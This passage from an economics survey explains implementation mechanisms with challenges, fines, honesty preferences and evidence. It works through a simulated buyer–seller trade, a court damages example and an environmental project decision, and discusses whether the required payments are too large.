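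In the new mechanism, both reports describe everybody, and a participant's claim about the state can also conflict with what the same participant reports about themselves. The payments remove false claims in two stages:

- Anyone whose claim draws a challenge from another participant pays 2η, so nobody makes such a claim.
- That leaves false claims that only the claimant's own self-report challenges. A tiny fine gives the others a reason to describe such a claimant correctly. The claimant then pays η because their claim conflicts with those descriptions, and would do better by telling the truth.

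It is less clear whether this mechanism is finite. The abstract calls it finite, but the literature review calls it infinite because participants also report their estimate of the probability that another participant is challenging their claim. Someone who reports probability c pays 2(1 − c)² if there is such a challenge and 2c² if there isn't. Unlike in an integer game, there is always a best number to report, which is the participant's honest estimate. In the simulation, participants choose only among 0, 0.5 and 1.

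### A simulated sale

The simulation has a buyer who values a good at 12 or 20 and a seller who can produce it for 2 or 8. The designer wants them to trade at these prices:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 8 | 10 |

Banerjee and colleagues set the true value at 12 and the true cost at 8, so the right price is 10. If both parties claimed that the cost was 2, the price would be 6 and the seller would lose 2. The seller can challenge this claim by selling half the good for 3, which loses only 1. If the cost really were 2, the seller wouldn't challenge, because the half sale would earn 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 6 − 2 = 4.

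The buyer can also challenge. If the others claim that the good is worth 20, the buyer can take half of it for 2 instead of all of it for 10. This benefits a buyer who values the good at 12, because the half yields 6 − 2 = 4 and the whole only 12 − 10 = 2. A buyer who values it at 20 would lose by challenging, getting 10 − 2 = 8 instead of 20 − 10 = 10.

In the dictator lotteries, a buyer who reports a high value buys the good for 15, and one who reports a low value does not trade. A seller who reports a low cost sells for 4, and one who reports a high cost does not trade. Both parties do strictly better by reporting truthfully.

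The simulated buyer and seller first chose messages at random and then used regret matching. Banerjee and colleagues ran the same test on two other mechanisms for comparison.

| Mechanism | Rounds until play settled on the right messages |
|---|---|
| New mechanism | About 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' 2022 mechanism | Typically 2,500 or more |
| The 2022 mechanism with dictator lotteries always possible | About 5,000 |

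The 2022 mechanism also led to much larger payments while the players were learning. In the third mechanism, which resembles Abreu and Matsushima's virtual approach, payments continued even after the players had learned, because the lotteries still came up occasionally.

These results on the speed of learning are encouraging, but they cover only one of the four states. In that state, the only lie that changes the price is the claim that the cost is 2 and the value is 12. Claims that the value is 20 still lead to the correct price of 10.

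The price table also has a problem in a state that the simulation leaves out, where the value is 12 and the cost is 2. If both parties claim that the cost is 8, the price is 10 instead of 6. To challenge this claim, the seller would need an offer that is no better than selling the good for 10 when the cost is 8, but better when the cost is 2. No such offer exists, because the lower cost saves the seller 6 on a full sale and less on a smaller one. The buyer can't challenge either, because the buyer's preferences are the same in both states. The price table therefore violates Maskin monotonicity, and no mechanism can fully implement it in all four states, in either Nash or correlated equilibrium.

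Even 200 rounds is a lot for a contract. The simulated parties trade repeatedly with the same value and cost, and they pay charges to each other or to the designer while they learn.

### A small taste for honesty

The mechanisms so far work only when people's preferences differ between states, but in some problems preferences are the same in every state. For example, a court may want a defendant to pay for the damage done, but whatever the damage, the defendant wants to pay less and the plaintiff wants to receive more. No outcome falls in either person's ranking when the damage changes, so monotonicity would require the payment to stay the same too.

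Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, solve this problem by assuming that at least one participant prefers, however slightly, to tell the truth when a lie would bring no material benefit.

Suppose the damage is either 20 or 80, and both parties know which. The court asks both and orders the defendant to pay the amount the defendant reports. If the plaintiff reports a different amount, the defendant also pays a fine of 70 to the state. The plaintiff's report doesn't affect what the plaintiff receives, so even a slight preference for honesty makes truth the plaintiff's strictly dominant choice. A defendant who caused damage of 80 knows this, and so expects to pay 80 by telling the truth or 20 + 70 = 90 by lying.

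The argument takes two rounds of removing strictly dominated messages. The defendant only has to believe that the plaintiff won't send a dominated message, which requires much less reasoning than the hundred rounds in Abreu and Matsushima's example. The prediction also holds under small doubts about the state, and there are no mixed equilibria.

The general theorem covers any social choice function with two or more participants, provided the designer can punish one participant, i, without affecting another, j. Kartik and colleagues call this *separable punishment*. Each right outcome must have a substitute that j likes equally well in every state. Participant i must like every substitute less than the outcome that is right in the true state. Large enough fines satisfy this condition, and so does taking away one person's goods in an exchange economy.

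Kartik and colleagues argue that their mechanism has an advantage over Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 mechanism because it uses strict rather than weak dominance. If a mechanism relies on weak dominance to reach a goal that violates quasimonotonicity, in some state a participant who expects everyone else to be honest has another message that is just as good as the truth. Under Kartik and colleagues' mechanism, the truth is that participant's only best reply.

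The weak point is the assumption that the plaintiff doesn't care about the fine. A plaintiff can cost the defendant 70 by naming the wrong amount. If the plaintiff enjoys this even slightly more than telling the truth, the prediction fails. Fehr and colleagues' experiments on retaliation make that a realistic worry, especially between people who are already in court. The person the designer picks as the checker must also have the taste for honesty, although either party will do if both have it.

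### Evidence that rules out some lies

A designer can also ask for proof. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, describe a government that must decide about a development project. It wants to approve the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm always wants approval, and an environmental group always wants the project scrapped. Each may have evidence that rules out lower levels of threat:

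| True threat | What the firm can prove | What the group can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nothing | Nothing |
| Medium | The threat is not low | Nothing |
| High | The threat is high | The threat is high |

The condition for implementation here is *measurability*, which Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman proposed in 2012. It requires the right outcome to be the same in two states if everyone has the same evidence in both. Banerjee and colleagues prove that measurability is necessary and sufficient for the existence of a mechanism that works whatever the participants' preferences, as long as people can submit all their evidence at once and the designer can use payments. The result covers mixed equilibria and holds with two or more participants.

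Each participant names a state and submits evidence, and the outcome follows one participant's claim, say the firm's. With payoffs scaled so that no change of outcome is worth as much as 1, the payments with two participants are these:

- A participant whose claim the other's evidence refutes pays the other 5.
- A participant pays 2 if somebody has not submitted all the evidence they would have if the claim were true.
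- A participant pays 1 if the two claims imply different evidence for that participant.
- If any claim lacks full support, each participant also pays up to 1, and pays less the more states their evidence rules out.

Suppose the true threat is medium. The possible lies disappear in order.

1. The group won't claim that the threat is low, because the firm could refute the claim and collect 5.
2. Neither will claim that it is high. Nobody can refute that claim, but if it were true, both could prove it. The missing proof costs the claimant 2. It also triggers the last payment, which leads both to submit everything they have. The truth would then have full support, so the claimant can escape the charge by switching to it.
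3. The firm might still claim that the threat is low, since only the firm can refute this. But if it withheld its evidence, the group's true claim of "medium" would lack support and the firm would have to pay the last charge. So the firm submits evidence that contradicts its own claim. It then pays 1 because the two claims imply different evidence for the firm, which is more than it could gain from the lie.

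The designer doesn't fine the firm for contradicting itself, because such a fine would discourage it from submitting the evidence that the mechanism needs.

Banerjee and colleagues also allow evidence to be costly. If the designer knows an upper limit on the cost, larger payments preserve the result. The remaining assumption is that some evidence exists and that its availability differs between any two states that call for different outcomes. If the firm could not rule out a low threat when the threat was medium, no mechanism of this kind could produce different outcomes in those two states.

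### Are the payments too large?

Critics can fairly object to the size of the payments in the basic versions of these mechanisms. In the three-person example, the outcomes differ in value by at most 6, but a single mismatch costs 14, and participant 1 could owe 42 if their full report conflicted with everything the others said. The court's fine must exceed 60 to protect a difference of 60, and the evidence mechanism charges five times what the outcome could be worth. These threats don't deter a participant who can't pay. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that people might be unwilling or unable to pay their fines, and Chen and colleagues mention the size of the payments as a possible drawback.

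Payments, like the integer game, arise only out of equilibrium. A designer who worries that a careless participant might win an integer game and choose a terrible outcome should also worry that one might owe several times the value of the deal. The payments are bounded, though, so the designer can calculate the largest one in advance and check whether the participants can afford it. The integer game's lack of a best reply has no similar remedy.

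With three or more participants, the payments can be as small as the designer likes. Chen and colleagues borrow Abreu and Matsushima's method of splitting the decision into many pieces and fining whoever first departs from the agreed report. In the three-person example, if that fine is 0.1 and we keep 14 as the bound on the value of outcomes and lotteries, each participant must submit more than 140 full reports. The whistle-blowers' test outcomes must also work without money, as c and d do in the example. Banerjee and colleagues prove a similar result for evidence.

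Chen and colleagues' limit doesn't include the penalties attached to the dictator lotteries, though they explain how to do without these penalties too. Using long lists of reports also means returning to a design that students handled badly in the laboratory.

Implementation is harder with two participants. Payments can still be kept small if some outcome is the worst for both participants in every state. No finite mechanism without payments works in Jackson's example, but the example meets this condition, so a finite mechanism with tiny payments works if the participants also value money in the assumed way. In most two-party contracts, a court would not impose any outcome that meets the condition.

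A further problem is that both parties would gain by agreeing to cancel payments that leave the pair. With three or more participants, the evidence mechanism can pass each fine on to other participants so that no money is lost, but this is generally impossible with two. In their working paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that parties who deal with each other repeatedly could replace the payments with better or worse treatment in future dealings, but they leave the details to later research.
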